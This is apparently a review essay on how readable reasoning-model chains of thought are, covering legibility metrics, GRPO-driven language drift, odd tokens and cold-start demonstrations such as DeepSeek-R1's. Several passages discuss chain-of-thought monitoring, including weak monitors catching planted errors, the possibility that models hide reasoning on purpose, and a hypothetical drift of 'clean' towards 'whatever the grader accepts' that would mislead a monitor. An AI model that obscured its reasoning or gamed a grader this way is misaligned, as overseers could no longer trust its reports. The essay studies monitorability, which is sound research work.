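A researcher can test what another model can do with a trace instead of asking for an opinion of it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) has a verifier model read the reasoning and predict the answer. This is simple to score, but a trace that only states "the answer is B" might score very well.

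Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, designed a more demanding test. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test (LSAT). They cut the traces at many points and gave the opening part of each to two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, to finish the problem. They counted only problems that all 12 large models had solved.

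Their main score, first-order transfer utility, is the weak models' average accuracy over all the cuts:

$$\text{FOTU}(T) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu_T(x)$$

Here $T$ is the model that wrote the traces, $X$ is the set of cutting points, and $\mu_T(x)$ is the weak models' accuracy after they read the first $x$ percent of a trace. For example, if they solved 30% of problems with a quarter of the trace, 50% with half, 70% with three quarters and 90% with all of it, the score would be the average, 60%. A second score measures how evenly the help is spread across the trace, so a model can't score well on it by revealing the answer at the start or leaving everything important to the end.

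DeepSeek-R1 came third of the 12 models on the main score, behind Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but came 11th on that score. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing models tend to write the least useful traces, and report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer. I would not rely heavily on that conclusion, because Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were third and fourth for accuracy, and the ranks in the paper's overall table give a correlation of only about −0.17.

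Longer traces generally scored better, with a correlation of 0.68. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens per trace, while Google's Gemma-3-12B, which came seventh, averaged 686. A small model may benefit from extra working that would exhaust a person, which could explain why R1 came near the top in this ranking but last with human readers. Roytburg and colleagues did no human evaluation, but they found that the ranking stayed broadly similar when they adjusted for length and when they used only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared.

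The researchers also tested whether transfer predicts how well a weak model, acting as a monitor, can judge whether a trace's answer is right. For mathematics traces with planted errors, the correlation between a model's transfer score and the monitor's precision (the share of flagged traces that really were wrong) was 0.90, and 0.84 after adjusting for length. For the models' own mistakes, the same adjustment reduced the correlation from 0.87 to 0.48. For science questions with planted errors, it fell from 0.77 to −0.09. The researchers' explanation is that a small model can recheck algebra but can't supply graduate-level chemistry that it never learned. Each correlation is based on about a dozen models, so the exact values are uncertain.

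### Which steps mattered?

Even a perfectly readable trace may not show which parts of it led to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. At one step the model writes that it may have made a mistake in setting up the problem, and at a later step that the mistake may be in the coordinates of point A. Both steps read like routine checking, but the first did not change the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

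The researchers got these figures by restarting the model 50 times from each step and counting how often it reached the same final answer. The change in that frequency from one step to the next is called the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. They then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. Capable models beat a baseline based only on how common such steps are, but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the estimates. Fine-tuning a model for the task brought it close to that limit on traces with wrong answers, but not on traces with correct ones. Most of the traces came from small Qwen3 models with their long-reasoning mode turned off, so the results could differ for larger reasoning models.

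### What developers report

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish an average legibility score with each major model, broken down by type of task. A language model would grade the reasoning from 0 to 4, after developers had calibrated it against human ratings. It would grade only tasks that the model being tested had solved, and only for readability. Separate tests would measure faithfulness and whether monitors catch harmful behaviour.

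Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They found that all three companies publish some evidence on legibility, and rated each as partial. Only Google DeepMind's measure matches the proposal. The companies define legibility differently and use different tests, so outsiders can't rank their models from the published numbers. Outsiders also can't check the scores without the raw reasoning, so Davies and Bearman also ask developers to give it to qualified third parties.

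The proposal deliberately lets each developer choose its own test, partly so that companies have no single benchmark to game. This worry is reasonable, and Emmons and colleagues advise against using their own scores as a training target for a similar reason. But this freedom also lets companies keep publishing numbers that nobody can compare.

Rare failures also barely change an average. If one trace in 50 were pure gibberish and the rest were perfect, the model would still score 3.92 out of 4. Scoring only solved tasks is a reasonable way to separate legibility from ability, but it excludes the traces from tasks the model failed. In Jose's original run, this restriction would have removed at least 42 of the 60 most illegible traces.

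## Why would rewarding correct answers change the wording?

An outcome reward ignores wording, but Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), DeepSeek's training algorithm, applies each attempt's score to every token in it. *DeepSeek-R1* calls this score the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts at one question, and std is the standard deviation. Suppose a model tries a question four times and gets it right three times. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43:

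| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| English, correct | 1 | +0.58 |
| Mixed languages, correct | 1 | +0.58 |
| Mixed languages, correct | 1 | +0.58 |
| English, wrong | 0 | −1.73 |

The two mixed attempts average +0.58 and the two English ones average −0.58. Training on this group makes mixed text more likely and English text less likely, though nobody rewarded mixing.

The gap exists only because the mixed attempts were right more often, and with four attempts that could easily be luck. If language made no difference and every attempt had an even chance of success, two mixed and two English attempts would still have different numbers of correct answers in 62.5% of groups. But luck would favour English as often as mixing, so most of these pushes would cancel out over millions of attempts. Mixing can grow steadily only if it is correlated with correct answers.

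Language mixing doesn't have to cause correct answers to be rewarded. Longer attempts might include more checking, and so be right more often, and also contain more switches because they contain more words. The reward would then increase mixing along with checking. (A hard question can't create this link by itself, because every attempt in a group is at the same question.) Until step 800 of the training run that Li and colleagues followed, mixed responses scored higher, but we can't tell from this whether the mixing helped.

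### What held DeepSeek-R1-Zero's wording in place?

Very little kept the model's wording close to the reference copy's, since the KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001. If the model came to write a certain Chinese word in the middle of an English sentence with a probability of 50%, where the reference copy would give it 0.1%, the simple formula given earlier would put the penalty for each such word at 0.001 × ln(500), or about 0.006. The reward for a correct answer is 1, so the model would have to write about 160 of these words to cancel it out.

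The penalty also went back to zero every 400 steps, when DeepSeek updated the reference. If a habit becomes ten times more likely in each stretch of 400 steps, it is 1,000 times more likely after three stretches, but the penalty is never based on more than a tenfold change. The run lasted for 26 of these stretches. A moving reference limits how fast the wording can change, but not how much it can change in total. With a fixed reference, the penalty would have been based on the total change.

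GRPO also uses clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a probability beyond a set ratio in one update. The ratio compares the model with the version that generated the attempts, so clipping also limits only how fast the model changes. For the first round of reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek set the limit at 11, because tighter limits cut off the training signal for many tokens and hurt performance. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a coding model from Meta, reports a limit of 1.25. Meta's team didn't use a KL penalty because they found it unnecessary with that kind of clipping.

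Even without any penalty, a model that uses its chain of thought as working memory needs text it can use, because text that confused it would tend to produce wrong answers and low rewards. But when the model can answer correctly without its reasoning, rewarding correct answers does almost nothing to keep that reasoning coherent. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* compared models trained to reason with models trained to answer straight away. On tasks where the reasoning had little effect on the answer and a verifier could learn little from it, the two groups' accuracy was within about five percentage points on average. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason were about 18 points more accurate. Across tasks, gains in accuracy did not correlate significantly with gains in how much the answer depended on the reasoning.

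### Earlier experiments with talking agents

Researchers ran into this problem well before reasoning models existed. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues trained agents to negotiate with each other in English. The agents' English drifted when they learned from the results of their negotiations, so the researchers mixed training on human dialogues back in to keep it recognisable. Lee and colleagues in 2019 and Lu and colleagues in 2020 also looked for ways to counter language drift. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) describes another remedy.

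Two other experiments bear more directly on meaning. In 2018, Mordatch and Abbeel showed that simple agents that started with no language could invent a code with reusable parts when they were rewarded for reaching goals together. In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues found that the words of agents that already had a language model shifted in meaning when the agents were trained on referential games, in which one agent has to get another to pick out the right object.

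These agents were small and needed to communicate, so the results don't carry over directly to a model working through an algebra problem. If anything, a reasoning model's use of words may drift more easily. Two agents can change the meaning of a word only if both adapt, but a reasoning model both writes and reads its chain of thought, and a single training update changes how it does both.

### What reinforcement learning permits

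Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tried to make the difference between rewards and demonstrations mathematically precise. They define the language drift of a model $\pi$ as

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for a problem $x$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Drift is large when the model gives very low probability to text that people often write. Nobody can calculate $P$, but the proofs only need it to exist.

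Sullivan and Koller model reinforcement learning as any series of checkpoints in which the average reward never falls. A model that responds to each question with whatever text a person would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer, would earn the highest possible reward. A model in training could move towards this behaviour step by step without ever losing reward, and its drift would grow without limit. Supervised fine-tuning rules this out, because moving away from the demonstrations increases the loss. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift under supervised fine-tuning has a finite upper limit, which depends on the starting model and the demonstrations.

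The proofs cover what each kind of training allows, and Sullivan and Koller say that reinforcement learning doesn't by itself cause drift. They cite other work suggesting that it tends to find solutions close to the starting model. The limit for fine-tuning could also be very weak, because it depends on the largest ratio between a text's probability under human writing and its probability under the demonstrations. For texts of thousands of tokens, this ratio could be extremely large.

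A further theorem is that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can reach. Drift is defined over answers as well as reasoning, so the theorem doesn't show that higher reward requires less readable text. A model that wrote perfect English and never got an answer wrong would have infinite drift, because people sometimes get answers wrong. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people struggle with, human-sounding reasoning leads to wrong answers, so if a model kept the reasoning and got the answers right, its words would have to mean something different. But the model could also learn to write the clear, correct argument that people manage only occasionally. The theorem doesn't exclude this possibility, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested it by experiment.

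Their experiments concern the first two theorems. They trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They trained each model either with rewards or on worked solutions, with five runs of each kind. To measure legibility, they cut the traces at ten points and had three other small models guess the final answer without seeing the problem.

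Llama's and Gemma's traces were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, even when checkpoints had similar accuracy. Qwen's were about equally easy to follow after either. Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen could already solve many of the problems. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer, whereas the other two models had to learn something new. They conclude that drift is a side effect of learning new behaviour.

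The idea is plausible, but three models and one dataset can't establish it, since Qwen differs from the other two in many ways besides its skill at arithmetic. It is also hard to separate strange language from bad reasoning in this test. After reinforcement learning, Llama solved 23% of the problems and Gemma 12%. In one of the paper's examples of drift, Llama confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. The researchers treat this as a change in what the words refer to, but it could just as well be an ordinary mistake by a weak model.

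They also had models from separate runs read each other's traces. For Llama and Gemma, the models trained on rewards understood each other's traces less well than the fine-tuned models did. The researchers interpret this as each run drifting in its own direction. If so, a model from one run might be a poor monitor for a model from another. However, the fine-tuned models were all trained on the same worked solutions, so we would expect them to understand each other's traces well even if the other models had hardly drifted.

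### Rival accounts of odd text

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of strange reasoning. The table includes three of them, plus two from the wider debate that concern length penalties and human shorthand.

| Account | Why the odd text appears | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Useful new language | It helps the model reach correct answers | Removing the odd text hurts accuracy a lot |
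| Pressure from length penalties | Training gives higher rewards to shorter reasoning | The odd text takes fewer tokens and packs more into each one |
| Aimless drift | Nothing keeps the wording in place | A penalty for odd text costs no accuracy |
| Accidental leftovers | The text happened to appear in successful attempts | Removing it costs little or nothing |
| Imitation of human shorthand | People's hurried notes were in the original training text | The text has human abbreviations and typing errors, even where they save nothing |

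1a3orn also suggests that nonsense could help a model break out of a repetitive line of thought, or that it might appear when two learned habits interfere with each other. The remaining possibility is that models hide their reasoning on purpose. 1a3orn finds this hard to believe when developers don't train on the content of the reasoning, and points out that some of the odd words in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 were at least as common on science questions as on tests of its honesty.

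Several causes could also act one after another. A stray word might first appear by accident, then turn out to be useful. This makes the predictions harder to test, because the result could depend on when during training someone tests them.

**Accidental leftovers.** Two technical reports provide the clearest evidence that rewards can reinforce useless text. According to *CWM*, gibberish usually lowers a model's rewards and so becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning. Later it can become more common again, because some attempts that contain gibberish succeed and training reinforces them. Meta's team saw this especially in long software engineering tasks. They stopped it by discarding any attempt containing a token that was rare in the vocabulary and had a probability below about one in a million at that point.

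In online debates, people have cited this as evidence that a model can reason in gibberish and still keep its task scores. Some of the attempts with gibberish clearly succeeded, but that doesn't mean a model's overall scores would hold up if gibberish spread. The same passage describes gibberish as typically bad for rewards.

The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on a small reasoning model, examines more closely how stray tokens get in. In one example, the model is counting parentheses in English when it writes a single unrelated character, then continues almost as before. The model was unusually uncertain at such points. The three most likely tokens typically had about 70% of the probability between them, and much of the rest was spread over a long tail of unlikely tokens. Each token in the tail is very unlikely to be chosen, but there are many of them, and the model samples again at every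 step. If the worst tokens in the tail had a combined probability of 0.01% at each step, a trace of 10,000 tokens would have a 63% chance of containing at least one.

If an attempt containing a stray token succeeds, that token gets the same positive advantage as every other token in the attempt. The report finds that gibberish is likely to reinforce itself this way. In the worst checkpoint, the detector flagged 19.9% of responses. A sampling rule that excluded extremely improbable tokens cut this to 0.1%.

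These tokens look more like unlucky random draws than a useful private language. If they helped, training should have made them the model's top choice, but that was usually a sensible token such as "the". Chance explains brief interruptions better than it explains long passages of strange prose, which would take more than one unlucky draw.

1a3orn doubts that aimless drift can fully explain the change in wording, because penalties for non-human language seem to reduce accuracy somewhat. DeepSeek's language consistency reward slightly lowered performance, but Mistral found no loss from its bonus for keeping to one language. Even a small loss wouldn't rule out drift as the whole explanation, since adding any second goal to training may distract from the first.

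**Compression.** Developers often penalise long reasoning because it is slow and expensive, which gives a model an incentive to fit more information into each token. A model that did this should choose more varied tokens, which would be measured as higher entropy. One small experiment, *Some evidence against the idea strange CoT stems from incentives to compress language*, looked for signs of this in Qwen3-4B. The version trained with reinforcement learning had about 0.7 bits less entropy in its reasoning than the ordinary instruction-following version.

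The author rightly calls this weak evidence. Text for users is full of varied adjectives that carry little information, and a model might drop these first and only later compress its real reasoning. Entropy would then fall before it rose, and comparing two finished models wouldn't show the pattern. Qwen3 models also tend to write quite readable reasoning, so they aren't the best models for studying what makes reasoning unreadable.

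### The case for human shorthand

1a3orn later looked at the reasoning of DeepSeek-V3.2, a model trained with both a length penalty and a language consistency reward. The test questions were puzzles about the order of events with animal names. Early in a trace, the model wrote more or less complete sentences. Further on, it left out verbs and the spaces after commas, shortened the animals' names and occasionally used a Chinese word. The abbreviations often save no tokens, even though they look like the beginning of a compressed language. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. "Cat" and "Ct" are both one token. When 1a3orn spelled out the abbreviated words in one passage, it went from 92 tokens to 89.

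A person writing by hand saves effort with "Dg", so the habit makes sense if the model is copying people's notes. A more striking clue comes from a trace in which the model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The final characters are both pronounced *dào*, and someone typing Chinese by sound could easily choose the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so it probably picked up the mistake from text that people had typed.

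This is good evidence about where the shorthand came from, but weaker evidence against length penalties as a cause. A penalty could make a model favour the hurried style it had learned from people, even though some features of that style waste tokens, because the reward applies to the whole attempt and doesn't single out the wasteful parts. Leaving out verbs probably saves tokens, and the 89-token version kept those omissions. Both accounts may be true, with human text supplying the style and the penalty making it more common.

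Critics also reply that the absence of a new language is only limited reassurance, because reasoning can become hard to follow when familiar words change their meaning. Suppose a coding model first uses "clean" for code without errors, then for code that passes the tests, and finally for anything the grader will accept. "Solution is clean, submit" would still be ordinary English, and a monitor would probably read it as a good sign. This change could happen even if the new meaning were no more efficient. People's private notes can likewise become impossible for others to understand even when every word is familiar.

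1a3orn's examples don't rule out a change in meaning, because they come from one finished model on one type of puzzle. Such a change would show up in a comparison of how a model uses the same word at different stages of training. Language mixing is a poor substitute for that comparison, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge, because bilingual people mix languages too.

Anthropic reported a more extreme case in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety report published with the models. In an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts, the company found that reasoning in a few reinforcement learning environments became illegible over long attempts, with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. The model typically returned to more normal language shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

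The printed example appears to come from a solitaire card game. Hyphens join nearly all the words, arrows mark the moves, and rows of skulls seem to mark dead ends. A keen player could probably work out some of it, since "9♥-celled" presumably means the nine of hearts went into a spare cell. The arrows and abbreviations resemble a player's notes, and "celled" is the sort of jargon people often invent. But it's hard to see how a length penalty would encourage a row of four skulls or a long "AAAAAAAAAAAARGH".

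The language was normal before tool calls and replies, which fits the idea that wording drifts where nothing constrains it. A tool call has to follow a set format, and people have to be able to read a reply. The illegible passages came from only a few environments, so they aren't typical of the model's reasoning. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning overall as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of its earlier models, with more jargon.

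## How do demonstrations set the style of reasoning?

Outcome rewards do little to shape how a model words its reasoning, so a developer who wants readable reasoning has good reason to set its style before training with those rewards begins. DeepSeek did this for DeepSeek-R1. It took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1-Zero had developed through reinforcement learning and had people and another model rewrite it in a human voice, rather than asking people to solve problems and write down their thoughts.

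### DeepSeek-R1's cold start

An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* describes the procedure:

1. The team collected thousands of varied reasoning problems, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero attempted each one several times. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities as they are and gives a good variety of attempts.
2. They kept attempts with a correct final answer and a readable format. SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, compared mathematical answers, so "2(x + 1)" would match "2x + 2". Other rules caught repetition and mixed languages.
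3. Human annotators turned traces into a more natural, conversational style.
4. A language model rewrote many more traces in the same style. DeepSeek-V3 also translated reasoning into the question's language, so some mixing had presumably got past the filter.
5. People checked the model's rewrites for quality and consistency.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned its base model on the results, going through them two or three times, and began reinforcement learning from there.

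The DeepSeek team wanted each trace to begin with an interpretation of the problem, followed by detailed first-person reasoning with reflection and checks. DeepSeek-V3 had to write the solution that follows the reasoning in a more formal style, concisely and without colloquial language, and add no step that was missing from the reasoning. DeepSeek quotes no similar rule against adding steps to the reasoning itself.

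For very easy questions, such as 1 + 1, the team showed DeepSeek-V3 examples with only two or three sentences of reasoning. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that models fine-tuned on long traces tend to reason at length even about simple problems, and these short examples may have helped prevent that.

DeepSeek says only that the set contained "thousands" of examples. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how the model reasons, says that the data came from several sources, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and that the exact mix is unknown.

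DeepSeek-R1-Zero had learned on its own to check its steps and try other approaches, and the annotators made this reasoning sound more human. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas DeepSeek-R1 more often writes "I", a change that makes no difference to the mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the model's vivid reasoning patterns mostly reflect "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and don't show that it has acquired human-like intelligence. So a "Hmm" in one of its traces is poor evidence of human-like hesitation. The annotators didn't supply all of this language, though, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero had started writing "wait" without any demonstrations.

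An edited trace is no longer an exact record of how DeepSeek-R1-Zero reached its answer. This doesn't make DeepSeek-R1 unfaithful, because it works out its answers using text it writes itself. But if the editing removed a messy step that had affected the answer, DeepSeek-R1 would learn to leave such steps out of its writing, whether or not it still did something similar internally. Nobody can tell from the finished traces how often the editing removed such steps.

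DeepSeek's main motive for the cold start was user experience, though it warned that first-person reasoning might win unwarranted trust. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) says instead that the cold start reduces instability early in reinforcement learning. Both reasons could be true, but neither has much to do with oversight. Annotators trying to make reasoning natural and engaging may not notice when the reasoning omits something a monitor would need.

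### The later round of 800,000 examples

After the cold start, DeepSeek trained the model with rewards for correct answers and consistent language, then used it to generate a much larger set of demonstrations. The full set had 804,745 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning traces, nearly all on mathematics or programming, and the rest covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation.

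The team kept only correct traces without mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. They describe the model's unfiltered output as "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", so the cold start and the language reward had not fully solved the problem. (Some code remained: the programming trace that DeepSeek printed has lines of Python among its sentences.)

For some of the other tasks, DeepSeek prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write reasoning before its answer. The team required short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no Markdown. The model also had to begin by considering who the user was and what they needed, including needs they hadn't mentioned. One printed trace, responding to a request for a short poem, starts "Okay, I need to help the user". The printed mathematics trace starts "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem" and later pauses because a result "seems too simplified".

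DeepSeek went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the new set instead of continuing to train the model that had generated these traces. This discarded every change that the first cold start had made to the network's parameters. If the annotators' style reached the finished DeepSeek-R1, it did so through the text that the intermediate model wrote. The finished model's readability is hard to credit to any one step, because DeepSeek had edited traces, translated them, filtered them twice and rewarded consistent language.

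DeepSeek puts the cost of creating the fine-tuning data at about $10,000, out of $294,000 for the whole project from DeepSeek-R1-Zero onwards. These figures cover only rented computing, not the annotators' pay.

### Why would the starting style last?

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model can generate plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning picks out and improves the good ones. Fine-tuning changes which candidates appear. If a base model used a certain style once in a million attempts, that style would appear about five times in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire run of 5.3 million attempts. If fine-tuning raised the chance to 1%, the style would appear about five times in every training step.

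A simplified calculation helps explain what happens after that. Suppose a model writes in style A with probability $p$ and in style B otherwise, and attempts in the two styles earn average rewards of $r_A$ and $r_B$. The model's average reward is $J = p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B$. If $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds of style A, training pushes $z$ in proportion to

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$$

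When both styles are equally accurate, this is zero, and the rewards don't change the balance set by fine-tuning. When B is more accurate, training shifts the model towards B, but slowly if the model rarely uses B. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 50\%$ and about 0.02 at $p = 98\%$, so the same advantage in accuracy pushes the model about a thirteenth as hard.

The numbers are only illustrative, because real models mix styles within a trace and GRPO also rescales rewards within each group. On this account, a style set by a cold start persists mainly through inertia. If the wording drifts for some other reason, an outcome reward won't restore the original style.

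Some developers use fine-tuning to give reinforcement learning a starting point. DeepSeek wanted a model that could use tools while it reasoned. Its existing data covered reasoning and tool use only separately, so the team wrote prompts asking for both at once (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). The model did this only occasionally, but the team considered that a sufficient basis for later reinforcement learning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the developers added a small amount of fine-tuning data for each principle that they later trained with rewards.

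Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how much prior exposure reinforcement learning needs. They trained small models (100 million parameters) from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew what each model had seen. Problems with the same underlying arithmetic could have different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In the first stage of training, one setting was common and the other was either absent or limited to a few problems with two operations. They then applied the same reinforcement learning to each model, with both settings equally represented.

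When the rare setting had made up 0% or 0.1% of the original data, the models failed to transfer their skills to it. With 1%, they could solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations. This is good evidence that training with rewards can build on a small number of relevant examples but struggles without them. But the result concerns arithmetic, and clear English is not rare in a base model's training data. Poor readability is therefore more likely to come from the lack of any reward for choosing clear wording than from a lack of examples.

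Demonstrations can also teach bad habits. *HaPRL* (2026) trained an agent to search images, starting with 7,267 demonstrations. The team removed 510 for having too many turns, then another 700 dominated by repeated long sentences or by phrases about recovering from a mistake. The paper reports that both patterns survived fine-tuning and came back as endless loops when the model worked by itself. Versions of the model with a lower fine-tuning loss, meaning that they matched the demonstrations more closely, often looped too. The team therefore chose a starting point for reinforcement learning by looking at the model's attempts on 20 unseen prompts.

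### Other developers' recipes

Other developers also get most of their traces from models, but few give readability as the main purpose. The table compares DeepSeek's cold start with those in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), *Pangu Embedded* (2025), *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025), *K2-Think* (2025) and *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Source of the traces | Purpose |
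|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Thousands, largely from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with human and machine editing | A better experience for users |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | A curated set, mostly in Chinese and English, plus attempts from reinforcement learning | Better "reasoning style and human alignment", and stable reinforcement learning |
| Pangu Embedded | Tens of thousands, generated by several cooperating models and refined with human help | Following instructions, finding and correcting errors, and stable reinforcement learning |
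| SAIL-VL2 | 400,000, from a model that had the correct answer in front of it | Step-by-step reasoning on complex problems |
| K2-Think | An existing set of traces distilled from another model | Structured responses, with clear reasoning before the answer |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | Synthetic traces, plus attempts from later reinforcement learning | Varied reasoning patterns and stable formats |

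GLM-4.1V-Thinking's developers had the aim closest to DeepSeek's. They wanted coherent solutions in a standard format and chose traces partly for their style. K2-Think's developers wanted clear reasoning, but in context they seem to mean mostly that the reasoning should come before the answer.

Pangu Embedded's developers wanted considerable variety in "reasoning patterns and linguistic styles", whereas DeepSeek pushed its traces towards a single style. Variety gives reinforcement learning more to choose from, which may help accuracy. By the calculation above, it should also make the style easier to change, because no single style starts out dominant. None of these developers appears to have tested that.

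LongCat's developers removed wrong, redundant or speculative actions from their traces, and shortened the early parts of long debugging sessions. This makes the demonstrations cleaner, but the traces show fewer dead ends than the original model ran into.

SAIL-VL2 produced its reasoning traces by giving a model both the question and the right answer and asking for detailed reasoning that connected the two. It then discarded traces whose wording overlapped heavily with the answer and balanced the lengths of the rest. Such a trace may be very easy to follow, but it is closer to a justification than to a record of someone finding an answer. A model trained on these traces might learn to write persuasive explanations without learning to notice when it has gone wrong.

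Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, tried to measure this difference while building a set of Greek demonstrations. They scored how much a text looks like reasoning, giving 40% of the weight to signs of backtracking, 25% to signs of checking, 25% to flowing prose rather than numbered lists, and 10% to length. Explanations that people had written to justify answers to common-sense questions scored 0.27, while a model's traces from solving the same questions afresh in Greek scored 0.68. The score may not be very useful for choosing training data, though, because the best-scoring traces worked no better than a random sample of the same size.

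They also found that a model asked to translate a chain of thought tends to return a tidy summary instead. This is a possible concern for DeepSeek's rewritten traces and for the model A.X K1, whose Korean demonstrations include material produced partly by translation (*A.X K1 Technical Report*, 2026).

### How few examples are enough?

A model that can already reason needs very few demonstrations to change a single feature of its reasoning style. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that kept reasoning in English or Chinese when told to use another language. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, using 100 translated mathematics traces in each of three languages. The share of its reasoning in the requested language rose to nearly 100% for Thai and Telugu and about 80% for Japanese, but accuracy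 fell. With 250 traces, accuracy recovered only slightly, and on some tests the model used the requested language less often than with 100.

The same researchers got a similar effect without any training. They started the model's reasoning with one sentence in the target language, saying that it would think in that language as requested. On AIME problems, a 32-billion-parameter model then used the right language 98% of the time, up from 46%, but its accuracy again fell. The model could evidently write in these languages already, so training on 100 demonstrations may mostly have changed the language it used by default.

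Kirouane and Petrocheilos used far more data, 59,107 reasoning traces, most of them synthetic. They started with models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA that wrote none of their 1,000 test traces in Greek, even when the question was in Greek. After fine-tuning, the models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. They also repeated one training run three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. Accuracy ranged from 68.7% to 76.4%, but the measured share of Greek was 1.00 every time. At least in this case, training set the language of the reasoning much more reliably than its quality.

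The number of examples needed probably depends on what the model already does. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) describes a science model built on Qwen3, which already has a mode for reasoning before it answers. Its developers needed only a small set of examples because they were restoring a format from the model's earlier training.

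A model can also learn a format from demonstrations without learning to use it well. In *InftyThink+* (2026), researchers cut existing reasoning traces into segments and had a language model write a summary after each one except the last. A model fine-tuned on these traces could alternate between reasoning and summaries, but the researchers say it had only learned to imitate the format. They used reinforcement learning to teach it to use the format well.

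Fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations can bring out ability as well as style. *A Survey of Large Language Models* reports that 3,900 traces were enough for a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters to match OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on mathematics. That result is old for this field, and Qwen2.5 models already had some of these reasoning habits before this kind of training.

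None of these studies shows how many demonstrations it takes to make reasoning clear, because they mostly measured language, format or accuracy.

### Reasoning data before fine-tuning

Developers can also shape a model's reasoning before they fine-tune it. They often add a mid-training stage, in which the model still learns to predict the next token but on a narrower, better selection of text. *K2-V2* (2025) released a mid-training dataset designed partly to shape reasoning behaviour. Because the dataset is open, other researchers could train models with and without it and compare how readable their reasoning is.

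In their artificial setting, Zhang and colleagues compared mid-training, reinforcement learning and a mixture of the two, using the same amount of computation for each and problems slightly harder than those in the original data. On the hardest problems, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. They also cite work suggesting that mid-training explains why Qwen models respond to reinforcement learning more readily than Meta's Llama models do.

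These results are about accuracy and may not carry over to style. Xiaomi's MiMo, for example, mixed languages even though Xiaomi had included varied reasoning patterns in its first stage of training. Mid-training also makes RL-only training harder to distinguish from a cold start, because developers may deliberately choose the worked solutions used in mid-training.

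## Does the human style survive further reinforcement learning?

A cold start sets only the style a model has when reinforcement learning begins. DeepSeek tested what happens afterwards in a small experiment, which Guo and colleagues describe in an appendix. They ran roughly 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning on two versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's demonstration data. Only one version earned an extra reward for keeping its reasoning in the intended language.

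The share of words in the right language gradually fell without the extra reward but held steady with it. So demonstrations alone did not keep this model writing in one language, which is about the simplest feature a readable style can have.

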